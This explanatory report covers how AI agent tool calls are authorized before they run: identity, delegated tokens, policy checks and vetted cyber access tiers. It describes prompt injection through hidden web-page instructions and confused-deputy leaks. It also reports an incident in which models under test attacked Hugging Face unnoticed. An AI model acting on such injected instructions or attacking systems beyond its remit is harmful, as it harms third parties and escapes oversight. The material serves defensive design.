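# Authorizing dual-use AI actions before they run: identity, policy, risk assessment and human review

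## What is authorized, by whom, and when

Pre-execution authorization is the decision to allow, refuse or escalate a specific action by an AI agent before it takes effect. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act on other systems, for example by sending files, running code, querying databases or operating equipment. A person can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot but cannot take back an email sent to the wrong address. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) says companies are moving from asking whether an output is acceptable to asking what the system may do on their behalf, and under what conditions. The decision is hardest when the action is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military ends or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones.

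### From request to effect

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes an assistant asked to compile a report from approved records, have it reviewed and deliver it to a designated recipient. The application passes the user's goal to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools, and the model plans to fetch the records, write a draft, get it reviewed and send the result. When it reaches the delivery step, the model produces a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with stated parameters. The operation might be "send email", and the parameters an address, a subject line and the name of an attachment.

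At this point nothing has left the organization. According to *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, the model only emits a request, and other code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. The outside effect begins when that code hands the message to a mail server.

A check can intervene at any stage of this path, but the information available to it differs by stage. When the user makes the request, the user and the goal can be known but the operations cannot, since "send the client the report" might result in one email or five. The plan lists the intended steps, which the agent may revise as results come in. The proposed call is the earliest stage at which the operation, target and parameters are all available, and the action has not yet taken effect. The receiving service also gets the operation, but often with only a credential attached and no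 information about the person or task behind it. After the message has arrived, a check can record the event or help repair its effects.

For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, takes the moment of the tool call as its unit of analysis. It defines a tool call as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit information. Reading counts because an agent can leak information by combining a permitted read with a permitted transmission. Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about the report. Reading the records, passing them to a hosted processing service, sharing the draft with a reviewing agent and releasing the result to an outsider each cross a different boundary and need a separate decision.

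Where a tool runs determines who can check a call before it executes. Some tools run in the deployer's own application, as Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains, so the deployer can add a check before they run. Others, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, which return the finished results in the same response, so only Anthropic could check the search before it runs. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, does not require a check. Its specification lets a model discover and invoke tools automatically. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but leaves the form of that interaction to whoever builds the application.

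### Authentication, authorization and the two components of a check

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorization is the decision to permit or deny that party access to something. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with a woman who guards one company's gate during the week and works as a shift manager for another company at the weekend. An identity check would confirm who she is on either day, but it would not make her a gate guard at the second company.

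Agents widen the gap between holding a valid credential and having authority for a particular call. OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, attaches permissions to a credential. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission of this kind, such as "email.send", does not specify the recipient, the content or the task.

An agent's authority always comes from a person or organization, called the principal. Hu and colleagues hold that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of a principal with the authority to perform it. Zhou and Zhang define a principal's authority as the range of resources it may use and effects it may produce. In their terms, a grant passes part of this authority to an agent for one task, a permission covers one specific operation, and an approval is an explicit confirmation from the user or a reviewer that lets a sensitive operation proceed or widens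 the grant. The agent's list of tools does not give it any authority, because the list shows only what the agent is able to invoke.

The check has two components. The decision point evaluates a proposed action against the rules, and the enforcement point intercepts the action and carries out the decision. NIST's *Glossary* makes the same division. In the report example, the enforcement point could be a proxy between the agent and the mail tool. It holds the message, passes the details to the decision point, and releases or drops the message according to the result. The system can fail because the decision point makes the wrong decision. Even when the decision is right, the system can fail because the agent sends the mail by a route that no proxy covers, such as a command line.

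Older security designs put the enforcement point between a user and a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places it on the action instead, so that it can stop an agent with lawful access to the data from sending the message or moving the funds. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) writes the decision as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call with its name, parameters and context, P is a record of the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, and Π is the set of rules. The function returns a decision D and a signed log entry L. The same inputs must always give the same decision. If the agent's record is invalid or the rules are unavailable, the decision is to deny. The platform must make it impossible for the call to run unless D is "allow".

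D has three possible values. Allow lets the call run, refuse blocks it, and escalate also blocks it, but only until someone or something with more authority decides. *Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling agents at execution, calls these values "permit", "deny" and "defer", and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses "review" for actions that are lawful but consequential enough to need a human. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the higher authority may be a person, a more authorized agent or an external workflow, and the agent's execution resumes only after that authority responds.

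*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) adds a fourth outcome, "modify". For example, a gateway might strip the attachment from a message and send the rest. This can also be described as refusing one call and allowing another, because a message without its attachment is a different action. Three outcomes are therefore enough if every changed call counts as a new one.

An authorization can also become outdated before the action runs. Zhou and Zhang observe that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message already waiting in a queue. A check made when the agent queued the message would have correctly approved it, but would not have stopped the system from wrongly sending it an hour later. The system should therefore make the decision as close to the effect as it can, or repeat it there.

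### Refusals, sandboxes and monitoring

Three other safeguards resemble pre-execution authorization and often run alongside it. The most familiar is trained refusal. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a model may not produce the tool call at all. Refusal needs no gateway and is built into the model wherever it runs, but it is a tendency that a clever prompt can defeat and further training can erase. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and finds that fine-tuning (additional training after release) removes the enforcement mechanisms inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. Surapani and colleagues accordingly treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

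That advantage lasts only as long as the party running the platform wants to keep the control in place. None of Ansari's twenty mechanisms is rated adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, with a second rater on seven of the twenty, but the conclusion hardly depends on them, because whoever operates the enforcement point can switch it off.

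A sandbox restricts which resources a running program can reach, such as folders or network addresses, so that any damage from misbehaving code stays inside. Authorization determines whether a particular principal may take a particular action. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail will let a confidential drawing go to a competitor as well as to a maintenance contractor, since both messages are outgoing mail. The two controls can share machinery. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests. This confines the browser and also provides a place to enforce an authorization decision about each request.

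Monitoring looks for bad actions after they have occurred. This may be enough for an order that the buyer can cancel, and it causes no delay. It comes too late for a file that has left the country, although it may still prevent the next transfer. The Mondaq commentary warns that an agent can repeat a mistake before any human process detects it. Monitoring also depends on records, which authorization produces. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the system logs every decision, whether or not the action proceeds, so a reviewer can see what an agent attempted as well as what it did.

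### Two senses of dual use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) includes both senses of "dual-use" in one definition. People can use AI systems, and the knowledge of how to design them, for civilian and military purposes and, more broadly, for beneficial and harmful ones. The report argues that AI is dual-use in the way human intelligence is, because some tasks that require intelligence are benign and others are not, and that researchers therefore cannot simply avoid producing work that someone might use for harm.

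The narrow sense (civilian and military) and the wide sense (beneficial and harmful) overlap but are not the same. A burglar who uses a civilian tool to disable a civilian alarm does harm with no military element. An army that buys a navigation program for its rescue helicopters puts a civilian product to military use, which most people would not call harmful. The narrow sense is used mainly in law, where a military recipient or purpose can change what a company may ship. Developers who decide what their models should help with mostly have the wide sense in mind.

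The 2018 report focused on people who would use AI against others, and it dealt with whole technologies more than with single actions. It suggested further research on ideas such as licensing access to sensitive systems through a central provider. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still called proposals to require authorization for dual-use capabilities "currently hypothetical". It noted that the existing defense, trained refusals, failed against attacks disguised as legitimate requests.

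### Why the text of an action is not enough

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) begins with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask this in the same words as someone who wants a virus to escape those antibodies. Wybitul places such requests in a "grey zone", where harmfulness depends on who asks and for what purpose. A system that judges requests by content alone will refuse some legitimate ones (over-refusals) and grant some harmful ones (under-refusals).

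The argument also applies to tool calls, however good the check is. If a call is proper in one setting and improper in another, and its text is identical in both, any rule based only on the text must treat both cases the same way and get one wrong. In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 identical requests to scan a network, 980 from people entitled to scan it and 20 from intruders. A text-only check can allow them all and admit 20 intrusions, or refuse them all and block 980 legitimate scans. A larger model or a better-tuned threshold would not help, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two groups. If the check instead consults an outside record that wrongly rejects 1% of the entitled users and wrongly passes 10% of the intruders, it blocks about ten legitimate scans and admits two intrusions. Even a mediocre source of context can therefore work better than a perfect reading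 of the text.

Sending every ambiguous call to a reviewer does not fix a text-only check, because a reviewer who sees only the same text is in the same position. If the reviewer phones the customer, the decision is no longer based on the text alone.

The context has to come from a source that the requester cannot easily fabricate, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate. Safety training and content filters try to infer it from the conversation, but Wybitul objects that the user writes the conversation and can falsely claim to be a vaccine researcher. For agents, the requirement also covers the documents they read during a task. According to Zhou and Zhang, a trusted directory may supply evidence about who the authorized recipient is, but a retrieved document cannot approve a disclosure merely because it is in the agent's context.

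Gathering such context has drawbacks. Wybitul concedes that tying real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and that certificates available only in some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere. The burden on ordinary users may be small. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 percent of queries. But that estimate is for questions put to a chatbot, and the proposal is a framework without an implementation, so there is little indication of the burden on a company whose agents make thousands of tool calls a day.

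Three cases show what kind of context is missing, and how hard it is to get.

A vulnerability scan probes machines over a network for known flaws. Brundage and colleagues noted that software of this kind has both offensive and defensive applications. Whether a scan is proper depends on the consent of whoever owns the machines, but the call does not include that information, only a range of addresses and some settings. The information needed to establish this is usually recorded in an inventory of the company's own systems or in a contract with a security firm, and a decision point can compare the addresses with that document. This check is needed even when the user's identity is known, because a certified tester should not scan a hospital that never hired her.

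A drone route plan is harder to assess. The call contains waypoints, altitudes and times, so a rule can reject a route through closed airspace whoever submits it. But for a permitted route over a town, the coordinates are the same whether the drone carries medicine or a bomb. Brundage and colleagues remarked that the capabilities of a drone for delivering packages and one for delivering explosives need not differ much. The decision depends on payload and purpose, which no directory lists. A request from an established delivery firm is good evidence that the flight is legitimate, but a request from a thief with the firm's password would look the same. An operator who wants more assurance has to look outside the software, for instance by having someone inspect the load before takeoff.

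When a call sends a technical drawing abroad, it may contain only a file name and an email address, without even the drawing's content. To judge the call, the decision point needs information about what the drawing shows, which is in the file rather than the request, and about who the recipient is and what they will do with it. The email address does not reveal the recipient's employer or customers. Sending the drawing to the manufacturer's own factory may be routine business, but sending it to a foreign weapons program may be a crime, since export law can require a license for one recipient and none for another. The recipient may also be a trading company that passes the drawing on, so a check could verify every fact about the addressee and still not identify the end user.

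### Actions that are dangerous whoever asks

Some actions are too dangerous to authorize for any requester, and for these, checking identity and purpose can look like a way to rationalize approval. Wybitul's example of a clearly harmful request is how to modify a virus so that it avoids immune detection. If one wrong approval could kill a great many people, even a small error rate in checking credentials outweighs the convenience to the few honest requesters. The correct rule is then to refuse based on the text of the request alone, which is also easy to do.

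It is not always clear which actions should be refused no matter who asks, though. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* mentions that researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) may need access to capabilities closed to others. Some actions are therefore refused to almost everyone, with a few exceptions that depend on the requester's identity. Trusted access programs, in which a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the rest, handle such exceptions.

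Harm can also be accidental. An agent that erases a company's only backup does harm even if the company's owner ordered it, so checking the owner's identity again will not help. A flat ban would be too blunt because the owner may have a good reason. Escalation suits the case better because someone must review the action before the backup is erased.

The objection does not apply to a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests. Wybitul describes how an attacker can replace the forbidden question about immune detection with a series of mundane ones, such as the question about surface proteins. A ban on the original question does not block these smaller ones, each of which falls in the grey zone where the wording does not show whether a request is harmful. Requiring credentials for them would make such attacks harder, but Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may break down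 into concepts that are all indispensable for harmless work. In that case, each credential requirement would also burden legitimate users.

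## Identity: who is asking and on whose behalf

An authorization check that relies on credentials has to establish what they prove. "Identity" can refer to four facts: which person is asking, which organization that person acts for, which agent is making the call, and what authority the agent has received.

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to look for weaknesses in its network, and a tester at the firm gives part of the job to an AI agent that can run a scanner. The agent's request to run a scan involves a person (the tester), an organization (the firm), an agent (the particular program that calls the scanner) and delegated authority (permission to scan the hospital's addresses until the contract ends). Any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right. The tester may have left the firm, or the firm may never have had a contract with this hospital. A colleague may have started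 a second copy of the agent with tools that nobody reviewed, or the contract may have ended.

Companies have long experience identifying people and organizations. They verify people with documents, passwords and hardware keys, and use employment records to link them to employers. Some decisions also require facts that a staff directory may lack, such as nationality, because export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export.

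Agents are harder to identify. The model's name is not enough, because thousands of customers may run the same model with different instructions and tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked industry what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be fixed or last for a single task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. One existing standard it considers is SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The scanner can use such an identity to check which program is calling, but not what text the model has just read, so an agent with a valid identity may still be following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

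Many deployments don't give the agent its own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, says people commonly share their passwords with agents or run them under their own accounts on their own computers. The agent then has all of the user's rights, and the logs attribute everything it does to the user. If the tester's agent scans the wrong hospital, her firm cannot tell from the log whether she or the agent chose the target. An agent can also obtain a password during a task through elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature that lets it ask the user for more input. The protocol's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

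NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates it. This is easier inside a company than on the open internet. An online shop has little control over its customers' agents, and if a customer has shared a password with an agent, the shop may be unable to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is looking at ways to issue agents authenticators bound to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage.

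### How a delegated credential works

A delegated credential lets the agent act for the tester under its own name. It is usually a token, a short digital document that the agent presents with each call.

The firm runs an authorization server to issue tokens. When the tester signs in and approves the agent's request, the server creates a token that names her as the person represented, the agent as the holder and the scanner as the service that should accept it. The server signs the token with a secret key, and the scanner uses the matching public key to confirm that the server issued the token and that nobody has altered it since.

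The token also limits what the agent can do and for how long. An ordinary OAuth permission such as "run scans" would cover any target. With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, the token could list the hospital's address range and the permitted types of scan. The server adds an expiry time, perhaps an hour away. Whoever sets these limits has to predict what the agent will need. Booth and colleagues list this as an open problem, because an agent's actions may not be fully predictable when a company deploys it. Limits that are too tight stop the agent partway through its task, while limits that are too loose give it broad access, as a password would.

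A thief who copies an ordinary token can use it, because the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. NIST makes the same objection to API keys, the fixed codes that programs use to call a service, because a key does not prove who is using it. Tokens and keys are also often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession addresses token theft by having the server bind the token to a private key, which the agent keeps and uses to sign each request. A thief with only the token cannot produce the signature, but one who controls the agent's machine can, since the machine also holds the key.

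Now suppose the agent finds an unusual web server and wants a second agent, which specializes in web applications, to examine it. If the first agent forwards its own token, the second one receives all of its rights and appears in the log under the wrong name. In a better design, the first agent asks the authorization server for a new token that names the second agent and covers one machine for twenty minutes. The server grants the request only if

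R₂ ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₀ and t₂ ≤ t₁

Here R₀ is the set of operations the tester may perform, R₁ and R₂ are the sets granted to the first and second agents, and t₁ and t₂ are the times when their tokens expire. The condition on R prevents rights from expanding as they pass down the chain, and the condition on t prevents the second agent from continuing after the first agent's token expires.

The scanner also needs a way to verify the chain, or it has to trust whatever the last caller claims. One proposal is a specification called Transaction Tokens. According to NIST, it is meant to carry information about the original authorization through a series of calls by people and agents, so that authority narrows with each delegation. When the second agent calls the scanner, the scanner can then verify that the tester started the task and check what she allowed.

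A valid chain shows where the authority came from, but not whether the agent is using it for the tester's purpose. For example, her grant might include reading certain configuration files, and a malicious web page might cause the first agent to have the second one read them and send their contents in a request to an outside address. If the grant also allows outgoing requests, every token is valid and each set of rights is narrower than the one before. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

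Revocation is the last step. When the hospital cancels the contract, the firm sets its server to stop issuing tokens for the job. But a scanner that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept existing tokens until they expire. If tokens last 60 minutes, the agent may keep its access for up to 60 minutes after the cancellation, and for 30 minutes on average if cancellations come at random times. Five-minute tokens cut the longest delay to five minutes but require twelve times as many renewals. The scanner could instead check every call with the server, which removes most of the delay but stops all work when the server is down. None of these options retrieves data the agent has already sent.

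### Where the US standards stand

Most of the parts described above exist as separate standards, and US work mainly aims to fit them together for agents. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes convening industry, finding gaps and producing voluntary guidelines, along with basic research on how agents authenticate themselves to people and to each other.

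The more concrete project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The project opened with the paper by Booth and colleagues, which proposed testing OAuth, SPIFFE and several related standards on three kinds of company agent: assistants for office work, agents that analyze security data, and agents that write and deploy software. The paper left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first effort. This omission matters for dual-use actions because the request that most needs checking may well come from another organization's agent.

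Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On October 27, Booth (2026) posted ten design principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them. Under these principles, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. What an agent may do should be kept separate from what it decides to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. To stop a confused deputy, NIST wants delegation, minimal rights, separate policy and deterministic decisions used together, since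 none is enough alone.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples, but in November 2026 NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) A company that deploys agents today can therefore follow NIST's advice on tokens but has no finished NIST design to copy.

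### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

Identity can also determine which capabilities a developer makes available. A detailed example of trusted access is OpenAI's program for cybersecurity work, first called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak Trusted Access.

In June 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, required stronger verification and was for authorized offensive testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

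In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system that normally screens cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI may require applicants to describe their organization and its security expertise, explain the defensive work they want to do, name the account they will use, and provide information for verification. It then weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals must be at least 18. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Users must also accept a policy against cyber abuse, which covers dual-use activity "without proper authorization, or in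 excess of granted authorization".

Approval takes effect only when the organization's administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects and it is active for the specific request. The June rules called for an account reserved for internal security work, but a company can now enable Daybreak for just one internal project. This brings the program closer to a delegated credential, which should cover one task at a time.

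By November 2026 the tiers unlocked the following, according to OpenAI:

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
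| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

GPT-6 Astra has tighter limits because OpenAI classed it as the first model it planned to release that meets the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its internal safety policy. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that this means the model can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. At launch OpenAI gave the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies in the trusted access program. OpenAI would not name the group's members. The company said it would widen access through Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration. As of November, Blue access alone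 still left Astra's standard safeguards in place.

### What the two tiers change

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 1.5% for standard GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for the Blue version. Axios attributed the figures to "testing" without naming the tester, but they come from an evaluation that OpenAI created and ran internally. The requests included chaining several exploits, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a machine. The previous specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%.

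The difference between 1.5% and 2% is small because Blue removes the outside screening system but still uses GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained to refuse these requests. Red supplies a model with different training. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asked for a complete tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

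The figures are weak evidence of how useful Blue is for its intended work. Blue users mostly analyze malware, review code and respond to incidents, while the evaluation covers harder and more offensive tasks. It also measures how often a model completes a request, not how often the answer helps a legitimate defender. The results also depend heavily on which requests are tested. Forlini reports another OpenAI evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%.

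Red access does not always provide a more capable model. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI found that Sol with Blue access did best on a harder exploitation test limited to 300 turns. For many tasks, Red access mainly removes refusals, so its safety depends heavily on whether OpenAI has approved the right people.

### From identity to purpose

Vetted access assumes that a verified user probably has a legitimate purpose. This is reasonable because the application process deters people who want to stay anonymous, and few criminals can present a real company with a record of security work. Approved users have also given their real names and signed a legal statement, so they have more to lose if investigators trace an attack to them.

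Both reasons concern how the applicant is likely to behave in general, not whether the owner of a particular target has agreed to a scan. OpenAI allows Daybreak only on systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, and it makes users responsible for staying within that limit. In the hospital example, OpenAI can verify the firm and the tester without seeing the contract. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorized, and to enforce those limits with permission settings. Following this advice adds the missing check, but a customer with bad intentions can ignore it.

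The simplest case is an insider, such as an employee of an approved firm who decides to attack a former employer. The employee passes every identity check because all the information is true. The firm's administrator can reduce the number of people with access by limiting it to particular roles, and monitoring may catch the attack later. To block the call before it runs, the decision point would have to check the target against the firm's current contracts.

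When an account is stolen, the identity information attached to it describes someone other than the person using it. Since September 2026 OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts in Daybreak, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Programs that call the models directly may use an API key instead, and anyone who copies the key can use it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore also accepts requests only from approved network addresses. This would block a thief connecting from elsewhere, but not one who had already broken into the customer's network.

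The harm from a stolen account depends on what the account unlocks. A thief who sent 100 requests like those in OpenAI's August evaluation would get one or two answered through an ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol account and about 95 through a Red account with GPT-5.6-Cyber. A program that unlocks more therefore needs a lower rate of theft to keep the expected harm the same. If every answered request did the same harm, the theft rate for Red accounts would have to be about 63 times lower than for ordinary accounts.

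Resale is harder to detect because the approved customer takes part in it. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling access, relaying requests for outsiders or building Daybreak into products for other people. But a relayed request can arrive with the correct key from an approved address, just like the customer's own requests. OpenAI would have to notice other signs, such as an unusual volume of requests or a range of targets that does not fit the customer's business.

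According to Axios, OpenAI lets firms including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks use its models in security products and in work with customers. OpenAI relies on each partner to know who its customers are and what they have permission to test. This delegation between organizations has the same weakness as delegation between agents, because OpenAI's confidence in the final user depends on the least careful check along the way.

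An agent may also do something that nobody asked for, even when the user's identity is certain. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later, according to Forlini. Verifying the user would not have helped, because OpenAI was running its own models for its own tests. OpenAI lists both misalignment and misuse as risks of running models with fewer safeguards. It encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews an agent's more sensitive actions before they run.

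Identity checks are most useful against outsiders who cannot obtain a credential, and much weaker against people who already have one. The checks also leave a trail for investigators, which may deter insiders and resellers but has no obvious effect on a thief using someone else's name. An action that could do great damage should therefore require evidence about the target and the task as well as an approved user.

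### Legitimate users without access

Stricter vetting keeps out some people with good reasons to ask, most clearly independent researchers. In August OpenAI described its Blue and Red tiers as available to approved individuals and organizations. By November individuals could apply only for Blue, and OpenAI offered Red to approved businesses, though a few individuals held it as exceptions. A freelance researcher who develops exploits to report flaws may do the same work as a company's security team, yet Blue unlocks almost none of the advanced requests in OpenAI's evaluation.

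OpenAI says that giving defenders wide access to its best models is crucial, despite the risks of reduced safeguards, so that they can act before attackers can use similar tools at scale. This argument does not settle who should qualify for the most permissive models, and the current rule favors organizations. One likely reason is that a business has administrators who can assign access, maintain a list of approved addresses and remove an employee who misuses the model. A person working alone may be just as trustworthy but has nobody else to do these things.

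Researchers outside the United States may also find it harder to pass vetting. OpenAI's published criteria do not mention nationality, but identity and professional standing are easier to verify for some countries and employers than for others. Wybitul's concern about certificates that exist only in some countries also applies here. Vetting can exclude these researchers without any rule against them, because the reviewer cannot confirm what they say.

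Exclusion also weakens security. Forlini reports that when Hugging Face was responding to the July attack, Anthropic's models refused to help, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. A defender with no approved account may not have time to apply for one during an attack, and attackers can also use the open model it falls back on. Companies that expect to need such help can apply in advance or hire a security firm that already has access, though the firm will need clear authority to test their systems.

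## Policy: rules checked outside the model

A company can use a valid credential to establish who is asking, but it still needs rules about what that person's agent may do. Most companies already have such rules in writing. The security firm's handbook might include the sentence "Testers may scan only systems that a current contract covers." The developer of the firm's agent could paste this sentence into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. The developer could also turn it into a rule that a program outside the model checks before each scan.

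### From a written rule to a decision

The firm first decides which tool calls the sentence covers, including command-line calls that can run scans as well as calls to the scanner itself. It then matches each phrase to a fact that a program can look up. For "a current contract", the program could compare the target addresses with those in the firm's contract records, and the date of the call with the start and end of the contract. The firm has to settle some cases in advance, such as whether a contract stays current while the two sides negotiate a renewal, because the program cannot ask a manager as a human tester could. The firm then tests the rule on calls whose correct result it already knows, and installs it at the decision point, where the agent cannot edit it.

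*NOMOS* (2026), a system for compiling written policies into checks on tool calls, reviews earlier ways to do this. Engineers can write every check by hand, which keeps the model out of the decision but makes the engineers a bottleneck. A model can turn the policy document into a checklist for each tool, but in one such system another model applies the checklist, so the decision still depends on a model's judgment. Other systems have a model draft formal rules in advance, check the draft, and leave enforcement to a deterministic program. This saves labor on long policies, but any translation error that survives the review becomes part of the rule. For example, if a policy allows scans only under a current contract, and the review doesn't catch that the draft drops the word "current", the program will approve scans under expired contracts every time.

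### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns the roles to people or agents. The firm could create a "tester" role that permits use of the scanner and assign it to each tester's agent. This is easy to administer, and an auditor can see who may scan by listing everyone with the role. But the role permits a scan of any address, including those of a hospital that never hired the firm. The firm could create a separate role for each client and type of scan, but with 40 clients and three types it would need 120 roles, and someone would have to withdraw the right ones whenever a contract ended.

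Attribute-based access control instead checks facts about each request against a policy. Hu and colleagues define these facts as attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and, in some cases, the environment. In the scanning example, the subject is the agent and the tester behind it, the object is the target machine, the operation is the type of scan, and the environment includes the date. One rule can cover all 40 clients because the program looks up the contract for each call.

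This flexibility makes each decision depend on more records. If the contract database lists the wrong address range, the rule will produce the wrong answer. Auditing is also harder, because finding out who may scan the hospital today requires evaluating the rule against today's records.

Many systems combine roles and attributes, since a role can be an attribute. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) presents a proxy for the Model Context Protocol in which the agent's token contains its role, and a policy file maps that role to kinds of tools, such as payments or analytics. Dual-use actions usually need more specific attributes. Under export rules, for example, whether a drawing can be shared may depend on the recipient's employer and country.

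### Default-deny and conflicting rules

Under default-deny, the system refuses any call that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this approach, which they called "fail-safe defaults", in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which users quickly report, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and can go unnoticed for a long time.

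A system can apply default-deny to only some parts of a call. *Before the Tool Call* presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification in which each agent carries a signed record of its capabilities and limits. The algorithm denies a call if the passport is invalid, the policy is missing, the passport does not list the capability, or the agent's verification level is too low. It then checks the call against a list of rules, each describing a reason to deny. If no rule matches and the passport does not require approval, the call runs. Default-deny therefore applies to capabilities but not to parameters, which can take any value unless a rule forbids it. The paper's sample refund policy checks the amount, the currency and the reason, so a refund to the wrong customer would pass.

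Rules can also conflict. For example, a contract might permit a scan that a hospital safety rule forbids. XACML, a standard language for access policies, has several methods for combining the rules' results. *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson) lists deny-overrides, permit-overrides, first-applicable and only-one-applicable, and ITU (2013) also includes deny-unless-permit.

| Method | One policy permits and another denies | No policy applies |
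|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Not applicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Not applicable |
| First-applicable | The earlier policy decides | Not applicable |
| Only-one-applicable | Error | Not applicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny |

Under deny-unless-permit, a single permission outweighs any number of denials, so the method is less strict than its name suggests. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*, which is vendor documentation, describes its purpose as guaranteeing a plain permit or deny. For dangerous actions, a company usually wants to block a call if any rule prohibits it or if no rule permits it. It can do this by combining the rules with deny-overrides and then refusing every call whose result isn't "permit". This also blocks calls when there is an error, such as an offline contract database, for which XACML has a separate result, "indeterminate".

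### The enforcement algorithm

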